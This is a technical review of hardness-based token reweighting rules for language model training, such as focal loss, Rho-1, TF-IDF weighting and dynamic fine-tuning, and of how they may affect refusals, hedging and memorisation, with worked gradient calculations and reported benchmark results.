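# Hardness-based token reweighting in language model training, and its effect on refusals, expressed uncertainty and small safety datasets

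## How training weighs each token of a text

Token reweighting changes the loss function used to train a language model. The model learns by predicting each token (a word or piece of a word) in existing text, and the standard loss counts every prediction equally. A reweighted loss multiplies each token's loss by a factor. In hardness-based reweighting, that factor depends on how poorly the model currently predicts the token. Some rules give poorly predicted, or "hard", tokens more weight, and others give them less. Researchers have tested these rules mostly on mathematics and general skill. The rules may also affect behaviour that takes up little of the training text, such as refusing a harmful request or admitting doubt, but few experiments have measured this.

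### Predicting the next token

At each step the model uses the text so far to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the sum of the results, so they add up to one. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of only four words. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

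The target token is the token that appears in the training text at a given position. Cross-entropy, the standard loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. If the model gave "all" a probability of about 0.45 and "that" about 0.08, the loss is about 0.8 when the text continues with "all" and about 2.5 when it continues with "that". Training averages the loss over all positions, then uses gradient descent to adjust the model's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the average.

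Pretraining applies the cross-entropy loss to very large collections of text, mainly from the web, and produces a base model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then applies the same loss to prompts paired with suitable responses. A further stage, preference alignment, uses reward-based methods to train on pairs of better and worse responses. Token weights are used in the two cross-entropy stages, and much of the research on them concerns SFT.

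In both stages the model predicts each token from the true preceding text, even where it would have written something else. This is called teacher forcing. An early mistake therefore does not affect later predictions, so each position is a separate prediction problem with a known answer and can carry its own weight. Teacher forcing also limits what the loss measures. A low loss on the word "sorry" means that the model gives "sorry" a high probability after one particular stretch of true text, but it does not show how often the model's own writing reaches such a point.

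### The weighted loss

Let p_t be the probability of the target token at position t, and w_t the weight of that position. The general weighted loss over T positions is

L = (1/T) × Σ w_t × (−log p_t)

and plain training is the case in which every w_t equals 1. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?*, write several published rules in this form. Among them are focal loss, whose weights rise as p_t falls, and dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which uses p_t itself as the weight.

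Weights of this sort come from the model's own output, so they change whenever the parameters do, but Jia and colleagues treat them as constants when they take the gradient. The software computes w_t and then blocks any gradient from flowing back through it. This operation is called stop-gradient, and the resulting weight is called detached. Detaching the weight can change whether training raises or lowers a token's probability. For example, if w_t = p_t and the weight is detached, a step that lowers the loss on a token raises that token's probability. If the weight were left attached, training would minimise −p log p, which peaks at p = 0.37 and falls towards zero on both sides. Gradient descent would then lower the probability of every target token already below 0.37.

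Li, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that, for any detached, non-negative weights, the direct effect of a training step on one token's loss is either to raise the target's logit and lower its competitors' logits, or to do nothing. The weight changes the size of this effect but cannot reverse it. The proof treats each token separately. Because tokens share the model's parameters, a step on one token's loss can still move another token's logits in either direction.

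### The push on hard tokens under plain training

The size of the push follows from a short derivation. Let z_y be the logit of the target token. Its probability is p = e^(z_y) / Σ e^(z_k), where the sum runs over the vocabulary, and so the loss is

−log p = −z_y + log Σ e^(z_k)

Differentiating with respect to z_y gives −1 from the first term and e^(z_y) / Σ e^(z_k), which is p, from the second, so the gradient on the target's logit is p − 1. The gradient on the logit of any other token k is p_k. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so each step raises the target's logit in proportion to 1 − p and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. A detached weight w_t multiplies all of these quantities.

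The table shows how unequally three target tokens contribute to the gradient, even though each has a weight of 1. The last column gives each token's gradient share, which is its fraction of the summed gradient sizes.

| Probability of the target token | Cross-entropy | Gradient size on its logit | Gradient share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 33.3% |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 | 66.0% |

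With equal weights, the gradient is thus 99 times as large for the hardest of the three tokens as for the easiest. A rule that favours hard tokens widens this gap, and a rule that favours easy tokens narrows or reverses it. Without reweighting, the gradient size stays below 1, though weights above 1 can raise it past that limit. As p falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the loss doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, but the unweighted gradient size rises only from 0.99 to 0.9999.

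A token's weight can also be read as a change to its training target. Across the whole vocabulary, the gradient equals the model's prediction minus the target distribution, which in plain training puts probability 1 on the observed token. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) shows that a detached weight w_t between 0 and 1 gives the same gradient as a softer target, which mixes the observed token (share w_t) with the model's current prediction (share 1 − w_t). If the model gives the observed token a probability of 0.01, a weight of 0.5 lowers that token's target for the current step from 1 to 0.505.

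### Hard tokens, rare tokens and open positions

A hard token is a target token to which the current model gives low probability. Hardness depends on the context and the state of the model, and usually fades during training. A rare token is one that seldom occurs in the training data. Rare tokens tend to stay hard for longer. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) found that under plain gradient descent, loss falls more slowly on infrequent words than on frequent ones. Adam, a widely used optimiser, was less sensitive to this problem.

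Rare tokens and hard tokens overlap only partly. Word endings are often among the most predictable tokens in the model-written reasoning that *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) examines, so even a rare ending can be easy to predict after the rest of the word. Common words can also be hard to predict. "Okay", "Alright" and "Just" are among the most frequent low-probability tokens in *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026), because they occur where several openings would work equally well.

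Entropy, −Σ p_k log p_k over the whole vocabulary, measures this openness: how widely the model spreads its probability at a position, regardless of which token the text contains there. Suppose twenty continuations are equally good and the model gives each a probability of 0.05. Whichever one appears is hard, with a gradient size of 0.95, although the model has nothing left to learn about the choice. Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Entropy Calibration*, contrast the word "essentially", which "basically" could replace, with a final digit, where 5 and 6 are different answers.

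A token can also be hard at a position with low entropy. The model then puts nearly all its probability on one token and the text contains another. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, call these cases "confident conflicts". In their example, the model predicts "ball" and the label is "truncated icosahedron". To test how much such tokens matter, they removed from the loss the tokens in the bottom 15% for both probability and entropy. Ordinary SFT had lowered the model's scores on general benchmarks, and masking these tokens prevented most of that drop. Hard tokens therefore differ in their effects on a model, at least on its general skills.

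Diao and colleagues explain the damage by the very large gradients that confident conflicts produce. By the logit formula, though, confidence makes the gradient only modestly larger. For a target at p = 0.01, the gradient on the target's own logit is −0.99 whatever the entropy, so only the gradients on the other logits can differ. The gradient over the whole vocabulary has a length of 1.40 if a single competitor holds the remaining 0.99 of the probability, and 0.99 if a thousand competitors share it equally. Any larger gap must arise deeper in the network.

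Selecting tokens by low probability yields different words in practice from selecting them by high entropy. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, compared the 1% of tokens with the lowest probability and the 1% with the highest entropy in text that a 14-billion-parameter base model generated during reinforcement learning. "But", "Wait", "Perhaps" and "Alternatively" were prominent among the low-probability tokens. The high-entropy tokens were largely functional terms such as "sqrt" and "times", along with line breaks. Because the model generated this text itself, the comparison does not show how probable the same words are in a training set that people or other models wrote.

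### Rare behaviours and the average loss

Refusals can be rare in a dataset even when every token in them is common. "I can't help you" consists of very common words, and most of them are easy to predict from context, as "help" is after "I can't". The token that matters most is the first one that differs between a refusal and an answer. Similarly, whether a model admits doubt may depend on whether its sentence begins with "I", as in "I am not sure", or with a name or a date. Because a weighting rule acts on tokens, it affects these behaviours mainly through the few tokens where the possible responses diverge.

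Refusals and admissions of doubt make up a small share of training tokens when they are rare and brief. For example, if 99 of every 100 responses are 300-token answers and one is a 30-token refusal, the refusal accounts for 30 of 29,730 tokens, or about 0.1%. The token that decides whether the response is a refusal is one of those 29,730.

Suppose training lowers the probability of that deciding token from 0.9 to 0.1, so that in that context the model goes from nearly always refusing to nearly always complying. The loss on the token rises by 2.2, which adds 0.00007 to the average over the dataset. An improvement of 0.0001 on each of the other tokens would more than offset this, so the average loss would fall even though the model had almost stopped refusing in that context. These figures are calculated rather than measured, but the same reasoning applies to any behaviour that depends on a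 small enough part of the text. A developer who watches only the average loss could miss the change, and would have to compute the loss on refusals separately or count the refusals in the model's output.

Whether a weighting rule strengthens or weakens such a behaviour depends partly on how hard its deciding tokens are. Indirect evidence suggests that tokens expressing doubt are often hard. Besides "Perhaps" in the comparison by Huang and colleagues, the frequent low-probability tokens in *Filtered Reasoning Score* include "confuse" and "misunderstood". Both observations come from text that models generated while reasoning, so it is only an inference, though a reasonable one, that hedges in a fine-tuning dataset are often hard too.

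### Relative weights and the overall scale

Doubling every weight doubles the gradient. Under plain gradient descent, this has the same effect as doubling the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Under Adam, it has almost no effect. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If every gradient grows by a factor c, both the numerator and the denominator grow by c, and Kingma and Ba (2014) point out in *Adam* that these factors cancel. The cancellation is exact only if c stays the same over time and a small stabilising constant in the denominator is zero. Under a hardness-based rule, the average weight drifts as the model improves, and Adam's running averages adjust to the change with a delay.

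Differences between token weights still affect training under Adam. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) studies networks in which several tasks share one body and each has its own output layer. With Adam, a task's weight cancels out in its own output layer but still matters in the shared body, where the tasks' gradients conflict. The tokens of a language model share nearly all of its parameters, so by analogy their relative weights matter almost everywhere.

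Many implementations normalize the weights, which removes any scale they share. The algorithm in *POTracker* (2026) gives each vocabulary item a fixed weight wherever it occurs. It can then multiply the weights in a batch by the number of tokens and divide them by their sum, so that they average one. Three tokens with weights of 1, 1 and 4 end up with 0.5, 0.5 and 2, so the extra weight on the third token halves the weights of the other two. Other rules, such as the TALR loss defined in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), skip this step. TALR divides by the number of tokens alone, and because its weights never exceed 1, the whole loss shrinks.

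Relative weights can have large effects even when the average weight is fixed, at least when they apply to whole subject areas. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, pretrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. Their rule gives less weight to the domain with the higher loss and keeps the average weight at one. Mathematics ended up with about 2.3 times the weight of general knowledge. With the same data and number of tokens, accuracy rose from 27.67% to 39.80% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and from 31.40% to 32.24% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The comparison covers two domains and two measures of skill, so it supports the importance of relative weights but doesn't favour any rule for weighting single tokens.

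The common scale of the weights matters again when the loss includes a term that the weights do not multiply, such as a KL penalty, which grows as the model's predictions move away from those of a reference model. If a rule halves the average weight and nothing restores it, the penalty counts for twice as much relative to the training text, and the model stays closer to the reference regardless of how the rule weights individual tokens.

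## Rules that give hard or rare tokens more weight

Rules that favour hard tokens differ mainly in how they measure hardness. Some use only the probability of the target token, some use the spread of the whole predicted distribution, and some compare the model with a second model. Weights for rare tokens instead depend on how often each word occurs, so they do not fall as the model learns the word.

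### Focal loss

Focal loss comes from computer vision. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, for detectors that score about 100,000 candidate regions in every photograph. Only a few of these regions contain an object. The detector soon recognises most of the empty background, so each background region has a small loss, but there are so many of them that together they dominate training. Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by a factor that falls as the prediction improves:

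FL = −(1 − p)^γ × log p

The exponent γ (gamma) sets how strongly focal loss down-weights easy examples, and γ = 0 gives plain cross-entropy. At γ = 2, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 1% of its loss, and one with p = 0.5 keeps 25%. On COCO, a standard set of labelled photographs, the detector's average precision (an accuracy score out of 100) was 31.1 with the best class-weighted cross-entropy, 34.0 with focal loss at γ = 2, and 32.2 with focal loss at γ = 5.

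Easy tokens can outweigh hard ones in text as well. *Data Synthesis and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Low-Resource NMT* (2026) describes this problem in machine translation for Q'eqchi', a Mayan language. Confident predictions of articles and pronouns outweighed the smaller adjustments needed for Mayan word forms, so the researchers switched to focal loss at γ = 2 to concentrate training on rare suffixes. However, when Jia and colleagues fine-tuned models on mathematics, focal loss mostly scored below plain training.

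Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the model already fits. Lin and colleagues call it the opposite of a robust loss, which gives less weight to examples with large errors in case they are outliers. Under focal loss, a wrong label to which the model assigns a low probability therefore keeps nearly all of its weight.

### The gradient of focal loss

If the software detaches the weight, the gradient on the target's logit is the plain gradient, of size 1 − p, multiplied by (1 − p)^γ. If the weight stays attached, the product rule adds a second term, because raising p also lowers the weight. The size of the gradient is then

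(1 − p)^γ × [(1 − p) − γ p log p]

Since log p is negative, the second term makes the gradient larger. Lin and colleagues give this formula for a choice between two classes, and it also holds for the target's logit in a softmax over a whole vocabulary. Here are the three tokens from the earlier example, with γ = 2:

| Probability of the target token | Plain gradient size | Focal, detached weight | Focal, full gradient |
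|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.000003 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.298 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.970 | 1.061 |
| Gradient share of the hardest token | 66% | 89% | 78% |

With a detached weight, the hardest token's gradient falls slightly, from 0.99 to 0.97, but its share of the total gradient rises to 89% because the other two gradients shrink much more. Matching one token at p = 0.01 now takes about 970,000 tokens at p = 0.99, compared with 99 under plain training. The total gradient also drops, from 1.5 to about 1.1. Adam cancels most of that drop but preserves the change in shares.

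*Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues, 2020) writes the full gradient as the plain gradient times (1 − p)^γ − γ p (1 − p)^(γ−1) log p. At γ = 2 this factor is above 1 for any p below about 0.3, and it peaks at about 1.22 near p = 0.1. The full version therefore enlarges the gradients of hard tokens, though by less than a quarter. It also leaves more weight for tokens of medium difficulty, which is why the hardest token's share is 78% rather than 89%. Two experiments that both use "focal loss at γ = 2" can therefore weight tokens noticeably differently, depending on whether they use the full gradient.

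In *TLDR*, Wolf, Jiang and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt to give hard tokens more weight in language training. They wanted to stop chatbots from repeating themselves, and suspected that repetition arose when training ended before the model had learned the hard tokens. They objected that focal loss reduces the weight of hard tokens as well as easy ones, which may slow training. Their own weight is cos(πp) + 1, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct token, so it falls from 2 when p is 0 to 0 when p is 1. They report that this reduced repetition more than focal loss did.

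Wolf and colleagues keep their weights attached, however, which changes the result. In the three-token example, a detached cosine weight would give the hardest token about 80% of the gradient. With the full gradient, the hardest token's gradient doubles to 1.98, but that of the token at p = 0.5 also roughly doubles, from 0.5 to 1.04. The hardest token's share is then 65.5%, almost the same as under plain training. In this example, their version of the rule shifts weight from the easiest token to the other two.

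### MiLe loss and positions with several good answers

Su, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MiLe Loss*, object that focal loss also counts tokens as hard at open positions. After "I like playing", the words "basketball", "football" and "golf" all fit, so even a good model might give "basketball" a probability of only 0.18. Their rule replaces the probability of the target with the entropy H of the whole prediction:

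MiLe = −(1 + H)^γ × log p

The weight never falls below 1. With the paper's 32,000-token vocabulary and γ = 1, it could reach about 11.4 if the model spread its probability evenly over every token.

Su and colleagues argue that entropy is a better guide to difficulty, since at an easy position a few valid tokens share nearly all the probability. Their formula still gives open positions extra weight. The table compares the two rules at γ = 1, the value Su and colleagues used for both.

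| Position | Probability of the target | Focal weight | MiLe weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable token, one competitor | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.06 |
| Twenty equally good continuations | 0.05 | 0.95 | 4.00 |
| Model confident in a different token | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.06 |

MiLe loss gives open positions about 4 times the weight of predictable ones, compared with 95 times for focal loss. The two losses differ more in the last row, where the model is confident and the text disagrees. Focal loss gives such a token almost full weight, while MiLe loss gives it no more weight than a token the model already predicts correctly. This row would include both facts that contradict the model's belief and wrong labels. The weights are calculated from the formulas, not measured.

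Su and colleagues pretrained models of 468 million, 1.2 billion and 6.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a large public collection of English text. They measured average accuracy on eight tests of common-sense reasoning, with five worked examples in the prompt. The largest model scored 59.7% with MiLe loss, 58.7% with cross-entropy and 58.5% with focal loss. The 1.2-billion-parameter model scored 52.7% with MiLe loss, 51.8% with cross-entropy and 52.8% with focal loss. Doubling the training of the largest model to 200 billion tokens widened MiLe loss's lead over cross-entropy from 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the gain was larger when the prompt contained no examples, with 20.6% for MiLe loss against 17.1% for cross-entropy.

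The gains came with a small rise in average loss. Perplexity, which is e raised to the average cross-entropy, went from 5.47 to 5.49 on held-out text at γ = 1, and reached 6.32 at γ = 5. When Su and colleagues split the tokens by frequency, perplexity barely rose on the common tokens that make up 80% of the text, and fell clearly on the rarer ones. So the average can hide an improvement on rare tokens, just as it can hide the loss of a refusal. Su and colleagues also warn that noisy text produces high entropy too, so too much of it could take weight away from useful tokens.

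### Training only on the highest-loss tokens

A weight can also be binary. In *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training*, Liu, Benjamin and Zador (2025) train only on the quarter of response tokens with the highest loss. The other tokens still serve as context. The cut-off is relative, so a quarter of the tokens always count towards the training objective, even when the model predicts nearly all of them well.

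The rule is based on a distinction between reducible uncertainty, which the model would lose if it learned more, and irreducible uncertainty, which remains because the text could have continued in several ways. Liu and colleagues estimated both by running a model 100 times, each time with a random tenth of its internal units switched off. They counted disagreement between runs as reducible uncertainty and uncertainty shared by every run as irreducible. The loss on a token tracked reducible uncertainty more closely, while entropy tracked irreducible uncertainty. This is evidence against using entropy to measure what the model still has to learn, at least in fine-tuning.

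They fine-tuned three models of one to two billion parameters with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices. On Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with responses, they compared four ways of choosing the quarter of tokens: highest loss, highest entropy, a score based on a second model, and random selection. Another model then judged the answers against those of a model with ordinary fine-tuning. Only selection by highest loss beat ordinary fine-tuning consistently and by a statistically significant margin. Early in training, the selected tokens included structural ones, such as the marker that ends a turn. Later, they were more often content such as arithmetic.

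Models trained on the highest-loss tokens of Alpaca did worse on tasks outside the training data, including IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about format and length. Liu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The mask may also play a part, because dropped tokens contribute nothing to the parameter updates, so training on the selected tokens can make the model's predictions on the dropped ones worse. Within the training data this partly corrects itself, since a token whose loss rises far enough re-enters the selected quarter, but there is no such correction for skills that the training data does not exercise.

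Their repair puts a different loss on the remaining three quarters. They first fine-tune a copy of the base model on the same data in the ordinary way, and use it as a reference. On each low-loss token, the model being trained then learns to match the reference's whole prediction:

−Σ p_ref(k) × log p(k), summed over the vocabulary

The gradient on each logit is p(k) − p_ref(k), which is zero when the two predictions agree. Suppose the reference gives "big" a probability of 0.6 and "large" 0.4, and the text contains "large". Plain training would push "large" towards 1, whereas this term holds it at 0.4. This is called self-distillation because the reference has the same architecture and starting point as the model. Models trained this way improved on both the training task and outside tasks. The method requires a second training run, and the 25% figure was arbitrary, as Liu and colleagues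 acknowledge.

Discarding easy examples altogether has also been tested in object detection. Lin and colleagues trained a detector only on the highest-loss regions of each image and reached a best average precision of 32.8, compared with 36.0 for focal loss on the same network. Easy examples therefore still had some use in both fields, although the two experiments differ too much for one to confirm the other.

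### Rho-1 and excess loss

A token can have high loss whether or not the model can learn it. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *RHO-1*, studied this by continuing to pretrain TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. They saved the model after every billion tokens and tracked the loss of about 320,000 held-out tokens. They then fitted a straight line through each token's losses and classified the token by how much the line rose or fell from start to end.

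| Trajectory | Criterion | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| High to low | Loss falls by more than 0.2 | 26% |
| Low to high | Loss rises by more than 0.2 | 12% |
| Stays low | Change of at most 0.2, final loss no higher than average | 51% |
| Stays high | Change of at most 0.2, final loss above average | 11% |

The first two groups depend only on the change in loss, so a token whose loss fell from 0.6 to 0.3 belongs to "high to low" even though its loss was never high. Even by this definition, only about a quarter of the tokens improved noticeably. Many tokens with unstable losses came from disordered text such as timetables, bibliographic references and gibberish, but some were ordinary conjunctions, word endings and punctuation.

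Lin and colleagues choose which tokens to train on using a reference model, which they first train on a smaller, carefully chosen dataset. A token's excess loss is the current model's loss on it minus the reference model's loss. This equals log(p_ref / p), where p_ref and p are the probabilities that the reference model and the current model give to the target token. Training then uses only the tokens with the highest excess loss in each batch.

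A token to which the model being trained gives p = 0.01 and the reference gives 0.012 has a loss of 4.6 but an excess loss of only 0.18. A token at p = 0.2 to which the reference gives 0.8 has a loss of 1.6 and an excess loss of 1.39. The first token ranks higher by loss but far lower by excess loss. Ranking by excess loss therefore places a token low if it is hard for both models, whether it is a typing error, an arbitrary name or a true fact that the reference never learned.

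The selection is less strict than this suggests. Lin and colleagues kept 60% of tokens for the 1.1-billion-parameter model and 70% for a 7-billion-parameter one. If only about 26% of all tokens are the improving kind, more than half of the selected tokens must be other kinds.

The smaller model's average accuracy over nine mathematical tests was 38.1%, compared with 21.6% after ordinary training on the same amount of text. For the larger model, the figures were 66.2% and 55.8%. On a general mixture of 80 billion tokens, the gain averaged 6.8% over 15 benchmarks. Part of the gain in mathematics probably comes from the reference model rather than from selection itself. That model was trained on half a billion tokens of high-quality mathematics, some written by GPT models, and its scores pass information about that data into the main model's training. In a separate experiment, Lin and colleagues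 trained the reference on the same web pages as the main model and scored tokens by the reference's loss and entropy. Average accuracy then rose only from 21.5% to 24.8%, over a slightly different set of tests.

The loss on tokens that selection left out rose significantly during mathematical training. Lin and colleagues had seen no harm from this, but suggested adding an ordinary pretraining loss on text and code to prevent overfitting. They also proposed training a reference model on helpful, truthful and harmless text, so that a base model might acquire those qualities during pretraining, but did not test the idea. If it works, the choice of reference model would matter more than the selection formula, and a reference model trained only on mathematics would give no particular reason to keep the tokens of a refusal.

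Later methods make the selection less strict or don't use a separate reference model. *Towards Generalization of Block Attention via Automatic Segmentation and Block Distillation* (2026) adapts a model to block attention, which limits which parts of a text the model can use at once. A frozen teacher model processes each text with and without this restriction, and tokens gain weight in proportion to how much the restriction raises their loss. Tokens that the restriction does not affect keep a weight of 0.1, so they still have some influence on training.

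Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ssToken*, compare the model with an earlier version of itself. They score each token by its old loss minus its current loss, which favours tokens the model has already begun to learn. The rule does not strictly favour hard tokens, since a token that stays hard scores near zero. At the start of training the two versions are identical and the selection is close to random. They also object to selecting tokens by loss alone, because an uninformative token can have the same excess loss as one that is essential to the task. They therefore add a second score, which measures how strongly the model attends to the prompt when it processes each response token. On models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, the combination beat fine-tuning on all tokens by up to 4.3% and earlier selection methods by up to 2.8%.

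### Weights for rare tokens

Rarity weights need no second model and do not depend on the current model's predictions. A rare token therefore keeps its extra weight after the model has learned it, whereas focal loss would by then give it a weight close to zero. This is a reason to expect more memorisation of names, numbers and unusual phrases.

Li, Larson and Leach (2026), in *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss*, found the reverse in one kind of test. TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, is a measure from search engines that picks out the words most characteristic of a document. Before normalization, the weight of a token is

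w = tf × [log((1 + N) / (1 + df)) + 1]

Here tf is the number of times the token occurs in its sequence, N is the number of recent sequences in a rolling buffer, and df is the number of those sequences that contain the token. The method then rescales the weights in each batch to average 1, so the usual learning rate still applies.

To measure memorisation, Li and colleagues mixed 100 passages from Wikipedia articles into 20,000 sequences from the Pile and repeated each passage ten times. They fine-tuned five models with 1.1 to 13 billion parameters for one pass over this mixture, using either plain cross-entropy or the TF-IDF loss. They then gave each model the first 32, 50 or 100 tokens of a passage and generated a continuation by taking the most probable token at every step. The main score was the longest run of tokens that the continuation shared with the original.

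With LoRA, the TF-IDF loss shortened this run by 14% on average. The average fell from 4.46 tokens to 3.55 for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and from 2.44 to 2.07 for Pythia (1.4 billion), with no detectable change for TinyLlama. Two texts on the same subject can easily share three or four tokens in a row, so reductions of this size are weak evidence about memorisation in the ordinary sense.

The stronger result came from fine-tuning all the parameters of TinyLlama, which Li and colleagues did for no other model. After plain training, the model reproduced an average run of 8.30 tokens, and for at least one passage it reproduced all 128 tokens of the continuation. With the TF-IDF loss, the average fell by 58% to 3.50 (95% confidence interval for the reduction: 35% to 71%), and the longest run was 18 tokens. Perplexity on other Wikipedia text improved from 20.9 to 16.1, while accuracy on a question-answering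 test fell slightly, from 79.0% to 78.4%.

These results suggest that favouring rare tokens does not necessarily increase memorisation. One plausible explanation is that copying a passage word for word also depends on its common words. If the model ranks "a" above "the" where the passage has "the", the exact copy ends there, however well the model predicts the names that follow. Li and colleagues give a similar explanation, in which the loss gives less weight to the common tokens that determine a passage's exact wording.

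The formula complicates this explanation because it also gives a token more weight the more often it occurs in a sequence. At the batch size used in the memorisation test, the buffer holds 128 sequences, so the bracketed term is 1 for a token found in all of them and about 5.2 for a token found in only one. If "the" occurs ten times in a sequence and appears in every other sequence too, each occurrence has a raw weight of 10, nearly twice the 5.2 given to a word that occurs once and in no other sequence. Li and colleagues note that splitting words into pieces makes the formula a still less precise measure of rarity, since a rare word may consist of common pieces.

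The experiment shows that one uneven weighting reduced verbatim copying, but it doesn't establish that rarity was the cause. Li and colleagues compared their loss only with plain cross-entropy. A control that shuffled the same weights among tokens at random would show whether any uneven weighting breaks up long runs of copied text. Their test also leaves out paraphrase and deliberate attempts to extract training data. A model could stop reproducing a passage word for word and still output the one name or number in it that matters for privacy. A rule that did give such tokens more weight might make that more likely.

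## Rules that give hard tokens less weight, and where each kind works

In 2025 and 2026, much of the research on token weights turned to rules that give hard tokens less weight. A pretrained model has already learned a lot, so when it assigns a low probability to a token in the fine-tuning data, the cause may be arbitrary wording, an unfamiliar style or an error. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) introduced the best-known of these rules, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), in *On the Generalization of SFT*. They describe it as the direct opposite of focal loss and suggest that overfitting is now a bigger problem than underfitting for large language models.

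### Dynamic fine-tuning

Wu and colleagues derive DFT by comparing SFT with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, and a reward sets how strongly training reinforces each one. SFT instead trains on a fixed response y*. To put the two in the same form, they rewrite the SFT gradient as an average over the responses y that the model might generate, where π(y) is the probability of generating y:

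∇ log π(y*) = average over y of [ (1 if y = y*, otherwise 0) × (1 / π(y)) × ∇ log π(y) ]

The two sides are equal because the model generates y* with probability π(y*), which cancels the division by π(y*). In this form, SFT rewards only exact copies of the training response and multiplies the reward by 1/π. A response with a probability of 0.01 would appear on average once in 100 samples, and its reward would be multiplied by 100. Wu and colleagues blame this factor for SFT's poor generalization because it grows without limit as π approaches zero.

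They multiply the loss by π, which cancels the factor. The probability of a whole response is too small to serve as a weight (300 tokens at 0.9 each multiply to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴), so they apply the correction to each token separately. The loss at each position becomes −p × log p, with the weight p detached.

The derivation overstates the problem with SFT. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't sample responses, so it never draws the rare, heavily weighted samples in the derivation. *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025) points out that the cross-entropy gradient on the logits stays bounded. When the target token has probability p = 0.01, the gradient on its logit has magnitude 0.99, not 1/p = 100.

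DFT changes the size of the gradient from 1 − p to p(1 − p). The loss 1 − p has the same gradient, so DFT in effect maximises the average probability of the target tokens rather than their average log probability. The gradient is largest at p = 0.5 and falls towards zero on both sides. A token at p = 0.0001 gets one ten-thousandth of the gradient it would get without DFT, so the model can hardly learn it directly.

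Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 math problems with worked solutions, and averaged accuracy over five tests. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 15.92% before training, 18.01% after SFT and 31.58% after DFT. On Olympiad Bench, a set of competition problems, SFT lowered its accuracy from 15.88% to 12.63%, while DFT raised it to 27.08%. LLaMA-3.2-3B, which had little mathematical ability, gained fewer percentage points, rising from 1.19% to 3.24% with SFT and 4.65% with DFT.

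### Drift and the KL anchor

DFT takes its weights from the model it is training, so it can reinforce itself. A probable token gets a larger weight, training makes it more probable, and its weight rises again. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) argue that this loop concentrates training on a shrinking part of the data. They treat SFT as maximising a lower bound on a reinforcement-learning objective, and prove that DFT gives a tighter bound whenever the training responses differ in probability. However, nothing in DFT keeps the model near its starting point. *PriFT* (2026) also found more drift under DFT than under SFT.

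Anchored SFT adds a KL penalty to DFT, with a frozen copy of the base model as the reference. Zhu and colleagues compared the methods using 10,000 training examples from each of three domains. The figures are average accuracies in per cent.

| Domain and model | Untrained | SFT | DFT | Anchored SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 16.7 | 27.8 | 28.8 |
| Medicine, LLaMA-2-7B | 31.4 | 33.4 | 29.2 | 42.0 |
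| Code, LLaMA-2-7B | 20.3 | 26.4 | 19.8 | 27.0 |

DFT scored below the model before fine-tuning in medicine and code, but recovered with a KL penalty. The penalty alone does not explain the recovery, since SFT with a KL penalty scored only 31.0% in medicine. The amount of data also matters. With 100,000 medical examples, DFT reached 38.1% and SFT 35.7%. SFT can be unstable too. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the much larger Qwen2.5-72B on medical data, SFT cut its accuracy from 72.9% to 33.8%, while DFT lowered it only to 71.6%.

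The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes using Anchored SFT to post-train a 744-billion-parameter model, with the frozen starting model as the anchor. However, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically study which capabilities or behaviours a model might lose when Anchored SFT replaces SFT.

### Thresholds and TALR

A threshold is simpler than a sliding weight. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) kept ordinary cross-entropy but dropped every token with a probability below 0.2. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained this way averaged 32.0% on mathematics, compared with 17.0% for plain cross-entropy and 32.8% for the loss 1 − p. Ignoring the hardest tokens therefore gave nearly all the benefit of DFT in this test.

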